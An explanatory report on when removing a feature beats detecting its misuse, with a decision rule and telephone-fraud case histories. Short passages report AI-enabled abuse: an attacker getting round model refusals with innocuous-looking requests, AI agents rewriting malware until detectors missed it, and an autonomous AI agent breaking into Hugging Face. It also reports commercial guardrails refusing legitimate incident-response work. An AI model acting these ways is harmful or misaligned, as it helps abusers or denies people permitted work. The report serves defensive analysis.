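# When removing a capability beats detecting its misuse in AI-enabled abuse

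## What removal and detection are, and a rule for choosing between them

Abuse prevention means stopping people from using a service to defraud, harass, impersonate or otherwise harm others. Telephone companies, email providers, messaging apps, classified-advertising sites and AI developers all do it, and they have two basic responses. They can detect the abusers and stop them, or they can remove the feature the abusers rely on, which also removes it for everyone else.

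Removal and detection are both much older than generative AI, but AI has made the choice between them more pressing. Someone with a language model or image generator can now produce abuse cheaply, in bulk, and in ways that look like ordinary use. For example, people had xAI's chatbot Grok undress strangers in photos with the same editing tool that others used to retouch holiday pictures.

In this report, a capability is something a service or model lets its users do, such as forwarding a message or editing a photograph. Misuse is the deliberate use of a capability to cause harm, so accidents and clumsy use don't count.

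### One chat app, several responses

Suppose a chat app lets people attach files to their messages, and some of them attach malware, such as software that steals passwords or locks up the recipient's computer. The company that runs the app could delete the attachment button. This is removal, which means withdrawing a capability from all users, or from a whole class of them, without judging each use. The company could instead keep the button, scan every file, watch for accounts that behave like malware senders, and block whatever looks bad. This is detection, which means judging uses or users one by one and stopping those that look like misuse.

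Removal can also be partial. The company might switch attachments off by default, cap the number a user can send in a day, or allow them only for some users or in some versions of the app. As with full removal, the company doesn't have to decide whether a given file is malicious.

The Integrity Institute, a professional body for people who work on online safety, calls removal "feature omission", a term that also covers deciding not to build a risky feature. It also uses the example of malware spread through file sharing. A ban on file sharing would certainly end the malware problem, but it would block all legitimate sharing too. A narrower option, which the Institute calls an affinity filter, is to allow attachments only between people who have already messaged back and forth at least three times. The Institute judges that this would block a small part of legitimate use and still cut malware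 dramatically.

The method behind the filter is to divide a feature into narrower parts. The company can split attachments by file type, then by whether the sender and recipient know each other, then by how many people receive the same file. The Institute observes that as the parts get narrower, abuse tends to concentrate in one or two of them. In the chat app, that part might be programs sent to strangers. The company can block these and still allow photographs and work documents, so the only honest users affected are the few who had a reason to send a program to someone they had never talked to.

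The Institute gives no measurements for any of this, and the claim cannot hold everywhere. Splitting cannot separate abusers from honest users when both want exactly the same thing. An affinity filter also works only if three exchanges of messages take an abuser some effort, but an abuser can use a chatbot to make small talk with almost none.

### How to measure a detector

Four numbers describe detection. Recall is the share of all misuse that a detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate uses that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged uses that really are misuse. The base rate is the share of all uses that are misuse, and precision depends on it heavily:

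precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Suppose a scanner with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate checks one million attachments, 1% of which carry malware. It catches 9,000 of the 10,000 bad files but also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 good ones, so only about 48% of its flags are correct. If only 0.1% of attachments carried malware, about 8% of the same scanner's flags would be correct, because there would be fewer bad files to find among the good ones.

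Real detectors can be far weaker than that. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) cites a classifier that OpenAI built to recognise AI-written text. It caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. If half the essays in a set were AI-written, about 74% of the essays it flagged would be AI-written, but if only one in a hundred were, the figure would fall to about 3%. The classifier is now a historical example, and it looked for AI text rather than misuse, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

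Recall is usually the hardest of these numbers to measure. A provider can measure precision by reviewing the cases it flagged, but it has to estimate how much misuse it missed, for instance by checking a random sample of unflagged uses by hand or by planting test cases. Both methods work poorly when misuse is rare or when human reviewers cannot recognise it either.

### Why AI weakens detection

The most basic difficulty is that the abuse looks like normal use. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a meaningful share of the threat activity on its models falls in a "gray zone" of requests that are innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website. When the models refused to write plainly malicious code for one Russian-speaking malware developer, the developer asked for harmless-looking components instead and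 probably assembled them elsewhere.

Suspicious subject matter is also a poor guide to misuse. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than they use it to run them, so a filter that reacted to scam-like text could easily flag more potential victims than scammers. Surface clues also disappear once people discuss them in public. After long dashes became known as a supposed sign of AI writing, one scam network made sure its messages had none.

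A second difficulty is that AI lets abusers produce a large volume of messages with little effort. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, while advertising them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app. Neither the deception nor the money-making was visible inside any exchange, so a detector that read each message separately would have had very little evidence of misuse.

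AI labour also lets attackers respond to detection faster. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rewrite it until none did. Each new detection rule that defenders published used to create substantial work for attackers. Anthropic now sees that burden shifting back onto defenders, though it adds that this holds "at least in theory" for capable adversaries. It also reports that an attack's sophistication is no longer a good indicator of who is behind it. Because attackers can adapt this quickly, the recall a provider measures when a detector goes live may not last.

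Tests that separate people from programs are also becoming less effective. The Integrity Institute notes that it is getting harder to find small tasks that humans do easily and machines cannot. It says one person with basic coding knowledge can create accounts and content faster than a poorly defended platform can deal with them. Some services now use text-message codes, posted letters or government identity documents, which work better against mass abuse but are expensive and intrude on privacy. The Institute also lists a cap on the number of accounts per person, which is a form of partial removal.

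The third difficulty is missing context. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that a model cannot make informed judgements about safety because it does not know the circumstances of a request, so it will let misuse through and block honest work. The essay recommends putting defences where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses to counter phishing emails. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and does not always stay with one AI model, so any single company may see only a fragment of an operation.

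A wrong flag can hinder people responding to an attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent that was not bound by any usage policy. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that its staff tried to analyse the attacker's commands with leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own machines.

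The same incident is also evidence that AI can help detection. Hugging Face had spotted the break-in with the help of AI that sorts security alerts, and AI agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. OpenAI says that it looks at patterns of behaviour over time instead of isolated prompts, which recovers some of the missing context. Anthropic did find the dating network. But published cases are ones that a company caught, and Anthropic says its examples are not typical misuse. They show how abuse can hide, but not how much of it stays hidden. AI has probably lowered the recall of many detectors that look at one message or prompt at a time, but each service has to measure whether that has happened to its own detectors.

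### The decision rule

Removal and detection each prevent some harm and each impose some cost, so the choice between them comes down to a comparison. Over a fixed period, such as a month, let

- M be the number of misuses, each of which does harm h;
- L be the number of legitimate uses, each worth b to the person who makes it;
- r be the detector's recall, f its false positive rate and C the cost of running it;
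- s be the share of legitimate value that removal destroys;
- d be the share of the prevented harm that reappears elsewhere.

The share s measures the value legitimate users lose after accounting for the substitutes they can find. It is normally below 1 because substitutes are often available. For example, people who can no longer attach a file can often send a link to it. The share d measures displacement, the movement of blocked abuse to another method, place, target or service.

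Removal stops all misuse on the service. It therefore prevents harm of M·h, of which a share d comes back somewhere else, and it costs honest users s·L·b:

net gain from removal = M·h·(1 − d) − s·L·b

Detection stops only the share r of misuse. It costs honest users the value of the uses it wrongly blocks, and it costs the provider C:

net gain from detection = r·M·h·(1 − d) − f·L·b − C

Setting the first expression above the second and rearranging gives the rule. Removal beats detection when

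M·h·(1 − d)·(1 − r) + C > (s − f)·L·b

The left side is the harm the detector would miss, minus the part that would only move elsewhere, plus the money saved by not running a detector. The right side is the extra value honest users lose because the provider removes the feature for all of them instead of blocking a few by mistake.

Removal must also beat doing nothing, which requires that M·h·(1 − d) exceed s·L·b. This second test matters because removal can be better than a poor or expensive detector even when leaving the feature alone and tolerating the abuse would be best.

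In an example with invented figures, a service handles one million uses, of which 1% are misuse, so M is 10,000 and L is 990,000. Each misuse does $100 of harm and each legitimate use is worth $0.50. Removal would destroy 60% of the legitimate value. The detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate uses and costs $20,000 to run. The right side of the rule is 0.59 × $495,000, or $292,050, and the choice between removal and detection then depends on recall and displacement.

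| Recall (r) | Displacement (d) | Left side of the rule | Right side of the rule | Net gain from removal | Net gain from detection | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | $90,000 | $292,050 | $403,000 | $605,050 | Detection |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | $370,000 | $292,050 | $403,000 | $325,050 | Removal |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | $220,000 | $292,050 | $103,000 | $175,050 | Detection |

With 90% recall, detection is clearly better. Only about 48% of the flags are correct, but each wrong flag costs just $0.50, so all 9,900 cost $4,950. With 50% recall, removal is better, but raising displacement from 0.3 to 0.6 makes detection better again. Removal's advantage is the additional misuse it stops, which shrinks when much of the abuse moves elsewhere, while honest users lose just as much as before.

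If displacement is 30%, removal is better than detection when recall is below about 61%. If displacement is 60%, removal is better only when recall is below about 32%. Above roughly 70% displacement, removing the feature is worse than doing nothing.

#### What the simple version leaves out

The rule sets the cost of a wrong flag at b, which assumes the honest user loses only one use. Often the user loses an account, several days of work, or, as at Hugging Face, time during an emergency. In the example, even the detector with 90% recall becomes a worse choice than removal once the average wrong flag costs more than about $21. Removal can therefore harm honest users less than detection does when a provider punishes harshly on thin evidence.

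The number of misuses affects the choice even when the detector's performance doesn't change. Suppose recall stays at 90% and displacement at 0.3, but AI lets abusers make four times as many attempts, while the harm per attempt and the amount of legitimate use stay the same. The left side of the rule rises from $90,000 to $300,000, and removal becomes slightly better than detection. If the additional attempts are cruder and do less harm each, the left side rises less, because the rule depends on the product of M and h.

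Recall should also weight cases by harm, because skilled abusers tend to be both harder to catch and more dangerous. If a detector catches 90% of misuses but those cause only half the harm, r in the rule should be 0.5.

Displacement may differ between the two responses. Writing dR for displacement under removal and dD for displacement under detection, removal beats detection when

M·h·[(1 − dR) − r·(1 − dD)] + C > (s − f)·L·b

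It is not obvious in advance which of the two will be larger. Removal announces to every abuser at once that a route has closed, and may send the determined ones off to another service together, whereas a quiet detector may leave some of them trying and failing where they are. But abusers who merely lose an account have kept their methods and may carry them straight to a competitor. (If they come back to the same service and succeed, that is low recall and not displacement.)

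Displacement can change which measure is better. In the example with 50% recall, if removal displaces 60% of the harm it prevents and detection displaces 30%, the left side falls to $70,000 and detection is much better. If the two figures are swapped, the left side rises to $520,000. Removal can also beat the detector with 90% recall if removal displaces nothing and detection displaces 30%, which makes the left side $390,000. Displacement can also be negative, meaning that abuse falls in places where nobody took any measure. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits.

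Partial removal fits the same framework, except that it stops only a share of the misuse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an affinity filter stops 80% of misuse and destroys 5% of legitimate value, and that displacement is 0.3. Its net gain is $535,250, which is better than full removal ($403,000) and the detector with 50% recall, but worse than the detector with 90% recall. When a feature splits cleanly, partial removal is usually the right option to compare with detection.

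### When Anderljung and Hazell would restrict capabilities

The published work closest to this rule is a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell of the Centre for the Governance of AI. They describe a "Misuse Chain" in which an actor acquires the capabilities needed for a misuse, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. A defender can intervene at each stage. Against spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim), a developer could limit what a language model will write, an email provider could screen incoming messages, and the police could prosecute the sender.

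Anderljung and Hazell's term "capability intervention" covers both removal and some forms of detection. Deleting sexual images from a model's training data removes a capability. A filter that screens each prompt also counts as a capability intervention, although it is a form of detection because it judges uses one by one. Their arguments about capability interventions apply most strongly to removal, because it is the bluntest kind.

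Nearly every attempt to stop misuse also hinders legitimate use, and they call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. To assess it they multiply two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (% true positives ÷ % false positives) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The Value Ratio compares total harm with total benefit. The Targetedness Ratio compares how much an intervention reduces misuse with how much it reduces legitimate use. The paper's text inverts this second ratio, defining it as the percentage fall in use value divided by the percentage fall in harm. The equation is the version to use, since the paper later treats a high ratio as desirable.

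In the invented example, the Value Ratio is about 2 because misuse does twice as much harm as legitimate use does good. Removal affects every misuse and every legitimate use, so its true and false positive rates are both 100% and cancel out in the Targetedness Ratio. Removal prevents 70% of the harm, net of displacement, and destroys 60% of the value, which makes that ratio about 1.2. The product of the two ratios is about 2.4, so removal prevents about $2.40 of harm for each dollar of value it destroys. For the detector with 50% recall, the product is about 71.

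By these ratios, detection is about thirty times better, but removal has the higher net gain, by about $78,000. The ratio is higher when an intervention spares honest users, but it leaves out the harm that the intervention fails to prevent and what it costs to run. A product above 1 does indicate that an intervention is better than nothing, before running costs, which is the question Anderljung and Hazell set out to answer. To choose between two interventions that both pass this test, a provider needs the difference between gains and losses for each.

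They would usually prefer to intervene later in the chain, because restrictions on capabilities take effect before anyone knows what a user will produce or do with it, whereas later measures can take account of both. Their example is a question about the most effective ways to hack a particular network, which could come from a criminal or from the professional whose job is to secure it. The model's maker often cannot tell which, but an investigator who arrives after a break-in can tell much more easily. They make the same point about spear phishing, where the text may read just like a marketing email. A mail system can check details that aren't available to the model, such as whether the sender's address imitates one of the recipient's contacts.

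They nevertheless consider restrictions on capabilities warranted under three conditions. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of the paper, Anderljung and Hazell say that some or all of these conditions should hold.

- Interventions at other stages do not work well enough. Their example is nuclear weapons, which are so hard to defend against that states try to keep others from acquiring them at all.
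- The harm from misuse is large, either compared with the benefits or in absolute terms. An app built to undress people in photographs has little legitimate value to lose. Drug-discovery software has a great deal, but researchers who reversed the safety setting of one such system obtained more than 40,000 candidate toxins within hours, and harm on that scale justifies paying more for a well-designed restriction.
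- A restriction exists that barely touches legitimate use. For drug discovery, they suggest access through a controlled interface that withholds highly toxic compounds, with an approval process for researchers who need them.

Each condition corresponds to a part of the decision rule. Weak alternatives mean a low r, severe harm means a large M·h, and a narrow restriction means a small s. The rule adds displacement, which their ratios include only if it is counted as part of the effect on misuses. They do argue that restrictions can be worthwhile even when some people get around them, because fewer people can then cause harm.

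### Why a crude rule can be the better one

The choice between taxes and bans is a version of this problem. Economists usually advise taxing a harmful activity instead of banning it, because people who value it highly can pay and continue. Governments often ignore this advice, and Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* that the cost of enforcement helps explain why.

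If alcohol sold on Sundays carries a special tax, a shop can record its Sunday sales as Saturday's, and an inspector has to go through the books to prove it. If the law bans Sunday sales outright, the inspector only has to drive past to see whether the shop is open, and neighbours can report it too. The ban also stops some sales that did more good than harm, but an enforced ban may still achieve more than a better-targeted law that nobody enforces.

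In their model, an enforcer gains A from proving a violation, and proof costs c. Finding a breach of a ban costs nothing, while finding an unpaid tax costs a further K. When A is greater than K + c, enforcing the tax is worthwhile, and the tax is the better policy because it drives out only the firms whose activity does more harm than good. When A is between c and K + c, only the ban is worth enforcing. It shuts down the whole activity, good and bad, which is an improvement as long as the activity as a whole does more harm than good. When A is below c, neither policy is enforceable, and the government may as well leave the activity alone.

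Detection resembles the tax because both require someone to tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable conduct case by case. K represents the resources this takes, and AI raises K when it makes abuse look like ordinary use. The analogy is loose in two places. Removal needs less enforcement than a legal ban, since a company that deletes a feature from its own software has very little left to enforce. The model also focuses on inspectors' incentives and includes nothing like a detector that blocks honest users by mistake.

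Glaeser and Shleifer also acknowledge that crude rules lead people to look for ways around them. When the Mexican government restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, they kept borrowing through elaborate swap contracts with Western firms.

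## Telephones: restricted pay phones, toll fraud and cloned mobiles

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, American phone companies and the owners of public buildings had to decide whether to pursue people who abused the telephone or remove the capabilities they used. They tried removal against drug dealers who worked from pay phones, hustlers who sold stolen international calls at a Manhattan bus terminal, and thieves who cloned mobile phones. Removal seems to have done little against the drug trade, but it worked well at the bus terminal and almost ended cloning.

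### Pay phones and drug dealers

American pay phones in the 1980s had their own numbers and could receive calls. A drug dealer could stand beside one, take orders from customers and call a supplier, and nobody could trace the number to a person.

Police had trouble stopping this by watching the phones. In *Ringing Up Trouble* (Los Angeles Times, 1988), residents of Venice Beach said that as many as 40 people a night gathered around the phones there, some only pretending to make calls while they kept lookout. A police captain said the police could do little.

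Neighbourhood groups therefore asked phone companies to change or remove the phones. A company could block incoming calls, so that customers could no longer ring the dealer, or replace the push buttons with a rotary dial, which doesn't produce the tones callers used to reach a pager.

By May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ma Bell Hangs Up on Dealers*, about 10% of Seattle's pay phones could only make outgoing calls. Pacific Bell had blocked incoming calls on about 1,000 of its 120,000 phones in California, and US West had fitted rotary dials to 18 phones in St. Paul, Minnesota. In Oakland, phone companies had removed or altered roughly 100 phones over three years. Company officials estimated that these changes affected only a small fraction of the country's two million pay phones.

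Blocking incoming calls suited the phone companies, which earned nothing from them. In Washington, Chesapeake & Potomac Telephone restricted 113 phones in 1988 without losing revenue, whereas the 37 phones it removed that year had brought in more than $120,000 annually.

But dealers who carried pagers didn't need incoming calls, because customers could page them and they could call back. GTE, the local phone company, installed outgoing-only phones at one Venice corner in September 1988. A gallery owner complained that they made no difference because the dealers used pagers, and the police soon agreed that the measure had failed. The next month, GTE took out all but six of the 31 phones along a mile of the beachfront, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venice Hangs Up on Drug Dealers* (1988). The company's district manager expected summer tourists to have great difficulty finding a phone.

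The rotary dials in St. Paul targeted pagers. Pay phone operators pointed out that a dealer could get around a rotary dial with an inexpensive converter, and that honest callers lost access to voice mail and answering machines.

A rival company could also undo a removal by installing its own phone. GTE had removed 30 to 40 phones from the eastern San Fernando Valley and taken the bells out of another 50 to 60, but competitors installed their own phones at several of the same spots. In September 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *3 Companies OK Plan to Block Pay-Phone Use by Drug Dealers* reported that GTE and its two largest local competitors had tentatively agreed not to install replacements on any block where police had asked for a removal. Sacramento went further in January 1990 with a law that prohibited replacements.

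Restrictions on pay phones most hurt people who had no phone at home. Pacific Bell's spokesman called blocking incoming calls a disservice to them, and said that dealers and people without private phones tended to use pay phones in the same areas. The burden continued for years, and in about 1998 a Seattle Weekly columnist found two pay phones that did not accept coin calls at night, apparently at the request of the police. At least one still accepted phone cards, but children and poor people were the least likely to have them. The columnist found a working phone across the street, and a dealer could have done the same.

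Evidence that these measures reduced crime is thin, and much of it comes from people who had asked for the measures. A police captain who had helped to get about a dozen phones removed in Pacoima said that visible drug sales had fallen by 80% or 90%, but the police had made other efforts at the same time. In Long Beach, residents said they could sleep again after GTE removed ten phones in 1987, but the police had also begun to respond more often in those neighbourhoods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Phones Removed in L.B. in Effort to Chase Drug Dealers*. Pacific Bell, which had revenue to protect, informally polled police agencies and heard that the changes had made little difference. Police from Seattle to New York told the Los Angeles Times that they could not measure the effect, and that total drug sales had very probably not fallen much.

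The residents who campaigned for removal could still count it as a success. A community organiser in Seattle said that people kept awake by dealers' customers "don't care where they went". A drug market does more harm under bedroom windows than beside a warehouse, so moving it can help even if sales stay the same. But many of the people who relied on public phones lived in the neighbourhoods that became somewhat quieter.

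### Stolen calls at the Port Authority Bus Terminal

Pay phones at the Port Authority Bus Terminal in Manhattan supported a different trade, toll fraud, which means making long-distance calls at someone else's expense. The criminologists Bichler and Clarke describe how it worked in *Eliminating Pay Phone Toll Fraud at the Port Authority Bus Terminal*. Someone who wanted to call China or India would find a "hustler" at the terminal, who placed the call for a fraction of the usual price and billed it to a stolen calling-card number. Some hustlers got these numbers by "shoulder surfing", watching or listening as travellers entered them. Others bought them from middlemen who dealt with hackers.

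Hustlers also exploited companies' private telephone exchanges. Many companies let travelling employees phone the office, enter a code and make long-distance calls on the company's account. Hackers discovered the codes and sold them.

Detecting the fraud case by case was very difficult. The police had devices that recorded every number dialled on a line, but a record was useful only if an officer had also watched who was using the phone. People the police arrested were often back on bail the next day. In 1990 the terminal's management hired the Project for Public Spaces, a non-profit organisation that studies how people use places. Its observers tried to identify illegitimate callers at the busiest phones but found no reliable way to tell them from other callers, although the hustlers themselves were easier to recognise.

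The consultants had more success when they studied phones instead of people. They surveyed more than 300 commuters and learned that most used the phones to call home or the office about a delay. These calls took four or five minutes, and callers paid with coins or reversed the charges. Hustlers were therefore probably using any phone that earned unusually large sums from card calls. The terminal's 347 phones were also far too many. Grand Central Terminal had 210 and Pennsylvania Station had 96, and both handled considerably more commuters.

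By the end of December 1990, management had blocked the dialling prefixes 01 and 011, which callers used to reach foreign numbers directly. The hustlers left but soon came back, because they could still call abroad by dialling the access code of a carrier such as AT&T or MCI. Federal rules intended to protect competition prohibited the terminal from blocking those codes.

Management also removed 90 phones by September 1991 and put gates around 110 of the most troublesome ones outside rush hours. Commuters could still use the gated phones at rush hour, when they needed them most. The gates worked, and Bichler and Clarke link them to a severe drop in phone revenue between January and February 1991. But the gates were ugly, staff had to put them up and take them down every day, and closing off phones breached the terminal's contracts with the phone companies.

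Software eventually replaced the gates. The terminal installed 48 programmable phones, and a telecommunications consultant, John Gammino, used their records to work out how the hustlers were getting through. He also found that calls carried by AT&T in 1990 had averaged 15 to 20 minutes. Many later calls went to businesses that were closed for the evening or weekend, which suggested that callers were using the companies' exchanges to dial onwards. Gammino's program blocked international calls. It also disabled the keypad once a caller reached any of a long list of toll-free business numbers, so the caller could not enter a code and dial again.

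Management tried the program on 24 phones in March 1992 and had extended it to every phone in the terminal by June.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calls over 10 minutes (24 test phones, 12 days) | 713 | 388 |
| Calls over 100 minutes (24 test phones, 12 days) | 92 | 48 |
| Terminal's annual net profit from pay phones | $2,556,458 (1990) | $748,183 (1994) |

Some fraud probably continued on the test phones at first, because the trial only halved the number of very long calls, and few commuters spend 100 minutes on a pay phone. Tests in August 1992 found that a few international calls were still getting through. The block later became more complete, and nobody made an international call from the 24 phones between July 1994 and March 1995.

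Honest travellers could no longer call abroad from the terminal. They also needed coins to reach voice mail or pagers at the listed numbers, though few complained about that in later customer surveys. A good deal of the income lost in the 71% fall in profit had come from fraudulent calls that somebody else paid for, so the cost was smaller than that figure suggests. Bichler and Clarke also mention other reasons why revenue may have fallen, including fewer phones and a large reduction in the terminal's homeless population.

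Financial incentives help explain why the fraud lasted so long. Phone companies generally passed its cost on to customers, and the Port Authority earned revenue from the calls. The company that ran the phones at first resisted the new software, saying it would cost $350,000 and merely push the crime elsewhere. Bichler and Clarke conclude that the terminal's managers acted out of pride, because they were ashamed of running such a notorious building.

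To see whether the company was right about displacement, Bichler and Clarke looked at phone revenue at the Port Authority's other properties, the World Trade Center and three airports, and found no increase. They also searched a news database for 1992 to 1995 and found that coverage of toll fraud at the bus terminal had declined sharply, as had coverage of toll fraud at Grand Central and Pennsylvania Station.

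These checks could have missed a lot. The World Trade Center already had programmable phones and the airports were inconvenient, so hustlers had little reason to move to either. News coverage depends on both how much fraud there is and what editors find interesting. Bichler and Clarke give no figures for street phones in the rest of the city, or for what the hustlers did next. Their study also has no comparison site, and management was trying to rid the whole building of crime at the same time.

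Even so, the order of events is good evidence that the restrictions reduced fraud at the terminal. Hustlers came back when they found a way round the first block, which indicates that demand had not disappeared, and they left when later measures closed the other routes. They would have struggled to find a similar place, because the terminal was close to poor immigrant neighbourhoods and had shelter, toilets, cheap food and hundreds of phones that stood idle for much of the day. Several New York businesses had also set their exchanges to refuse calls from the terminals.

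### Cloned mobile phones

Early mobile phones identified themselves by broadcasting two unencrypted numbers, one for the handset and one for the account. A thief with a radio scanner could pick up both and program them into another phone. The programming took 10 to 15 minutes, according to Biderman, Blanchard and colleagues (2000) in *Cellular Telephone Cloning*, a report for the US Sentencing Commission. The network could not distinguish the clone from the original, so it charged the clone's calls to the customer. The phone company normally cancelled the charges and absorbed the loss. In a related fraud called tumbling, an altered phone transmitted illegally obtained numbers at random. Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff (2001), in *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US*, estimated that these frauds cost the industry about $800 million a year by 1995.

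#### Looking for clones

Phone companies could look for clones in their call records. Two simultaneous calls on the same account suggested a clone, as did a call from Los Angeles 20 minutes after one from New York. Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, tested such checks on records from the New York area, using sets of 5,000 "account-days", each covering one customer's calls on one day. Fraud had occurred on 20% of these account-days. The checks were right about 82% of the time, only slightly more often than a detector that never raised an alarm, which would have been right 80% of the time. Since nearly all their errors were missed frauds, the checks must have caught only about 10% of the account-days with fraud.

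Fawcett and Provost, who worked for the phone company NYNEX, built a better detector by comparing each customer's calls with that customer's own habits. A late-night call from the Bronx is normal for someone who lives there but suspicious for someone from Connecticut. Their system profiled each account over 30 days of honest use, then measured how unusual each later day was. For example, it could pick up evening calls from a customer who had never made them before. They had also tried classifying calls one at a time, but any classifier that caught a significant share of the fraud produced too many false alarms.

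The new detector was right about 92% of the time. At $5 for each false alarm and 40 cents for each minute of missed fraud, Fawcett and Provost calculated that it reduced the cost of fraud and errors from about $18,100 to about $5,400 per test set. This was a strong result, but it depends heavily on the share of fraud in the test set. A detector with 92% accuracy might, for example, catch 80% of the days with fraud and raise false alarms on 5% of the days without it. If fraud occurred on 20% of days, 80% of that detector's alarms would be correct, but if it occurred on 1% of days, only about 14% would be.

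The $5 covered an analyst's time but not the customer's annoyance. Even a correct alarm caused trouble for the honest customer, because the company had to cut off the copied number, which also disconnected the customer's own phone, according to FindLaw's *Cellular Fraud*. Profiling also worked only after a thief had made some calls, and Fawcett and Provost warn that thieves kept changing their behaviour in response to new detection methods.

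Radio fingerprinting could act sooner. Each handset transmits slightly differently, so equipment at the cell site could compare a phone's signal with the one on file and end the call if they didn't match. Customers did not have to change their phones. The trade publication Urgent Communications carried a claim that the most widely used system had reduced fraud by as much as 85% where companies had installed it, though that figure appears to come from the firms selling and using it. The main problem was limited coverage. Gregson (1997), in *Two Firms Take Advantage of RF Fingerprinting Opportunities*, reported that only about 2,200 of some 30,000 analogue cell sites in the United States had the equipment at the end of 1996, and that the two suppliers' systems did not work together.

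#### Making the copied numbers useless

Some companies asked customers to enter a PIN before each call. In New York, reported fraud fell by 80% between January and July 1995 after Bell Atlantic Nynex Mobile introduced PINs, but it then rose again, according to RCR Wireless' *Carriers Combating 'Clone 'n Roam' Fraud in Markets*. The phones broadcast the PINs too, and thieves had learned to intercept them.

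Authentication fixed this weakness. Each new phone contained a secret key, and the network held a copy. When the customer made a call, the phone used the key in a calculation that proved it had the key, without broadcasting it. A thief could still record the two identifying numbers but could no longer make calls with them.

Authentication is closer to removal than to detection, even though the network checks every call, because it stops everyone from making calls with only two broadcast numbers and doesn't estimate whether a call looks fraudulent. No honest customer needs that ability if their phone can authenticate. Under the decision rule, removal is the better choice whatever the detector's recall if it harms honest users less than the detector's mistakes would, unless it displaces more abuse or costs much more to introduce.

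The main obstacle to introducing authentication was cost. Fawcett and Provost noted in 1997 that about 30 million American mobile phones could not authenticate, and the networks needed new equipment as well. Some small phone companies decided it wasn't worth the money. An official of the industry's trade association asked why a company would buy $10,000 worth of equipment to fix a $2,000 problem.

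While only some networks had protection, thieves moved to the others. They copied numbers in one city and used the clones in another, where the customer's own phone company found the fraud harder to spot. RCR Wireless' *With Help of Authentication, Wireless Fraud Is on the Decline*, a report from an industry conference in 1997, quotes the security manager of a small phone company in Georgia as saying that protection in larger markets had pushed criminals towards smaller ones. His company then installed authentication too and made sure its roaming partners did the same.

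#### Did the thieves turn to something else?

Clarke and colleagues concluded that the industry had virtually eliminated cloning and tumbling by the end of the 1990s, with little sign that criminals had switched to other kinds of mobile phone fraud. People in the industry had seen it differently in 1997. Gregson, in *Subscription Fraud Comes Full Circle in Crime Game*, called subscription fraud, in which someone opens an account in another person's name and runs up bills, "the successor to cloning". A fraud manager at BellSouth told a conference that the industry had faced subscription fraud before, until criminals found that cloning was easier.

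Later figures help to settle the disagreement. *Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?* (Gregson, 1999) reported the trade association's estimate that annual fraud losses fell from more than $800 million in 1996 to about $150 million in 1998. Subscription fraud accounted for half of the 1998 losses, or about $75 million. Even if former cloners committed all of it, that amount was much smaller than the overall fall of some $650 million.

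The recorded figures probably leave out some subscription fraud, because an impostor's unpaid bill looks much like anyone else's. One fraud manager had heard that about a third of bad debt was unrecognised subscription fraud. Calls were also getting cheaper, so the same number of stolen minutes produced a smaller loss. A manager at Lightbridge, which sold anti-fraud products, doubted that the number of incidents had fallen. But displacement would have cancelled out the recorded fall only if phone companies had overlooked another $650 million of subscription fraud in 1998, nearly nine times as much as they found.

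Some cloners probably switched to subscription fraud, but most of the losses from cloning probably did not reappear there. Authentication may not be the only reason losses fell, since companies were also using radio fingerprinting and moving customers to digital networks in the same years.

The fraud that remained was subscription fraud, in which people opened accounts with false details. A manager at Vanguard Cellular said he preferred it to cloning because the company could shut down an account at the first sign that the details were false. Subscription fraud was harder on honest customers, who now had to show photo identification and pass a credit check before they could get a phone, and on anyone whose identity a thief had used.

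Criminals still hijack phone numbers through SIM swapping, in which a thief gets the phone company to transfer a victim's number to a SIM card that the thief controls. *A deep dive into the growing threat of SIM swap fraud* (Meda, 2025) reports that the FBI investigated 1,075 such attacks in 2023, with losses of nearly $50 million. SIM swapping is probably not displacement from cloning, because it came much later and thieves typically use it to get into bank and other online accounts, not to make free calls.

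### How often abuse moves elsewhere

Criminologists have looked for displacement after many other kinds of crime prevention. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures, such as better locks or redesigned phones, that mainly changed the circumstances of a crime instead of trying to change the criminal. These evaluations included 574 separate checks for displacement or diffusion of benefits. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. When displacement occurred, it was smaller on average than the reduction in crime the measure achieved.

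The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks these results down by type of displacement. Crime moved to other times in 36% of the checks for that type, to other targets in 33%, to other offences in 26%, to other places in 23% and to other methods in 22%. Diffusion to other places, at 37%, was more common than displacement to them.

The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of prevented crime that came back, which is what the decision rule requires. A measure that displaced 5% of the crime and one that displaced 90% would count the same.

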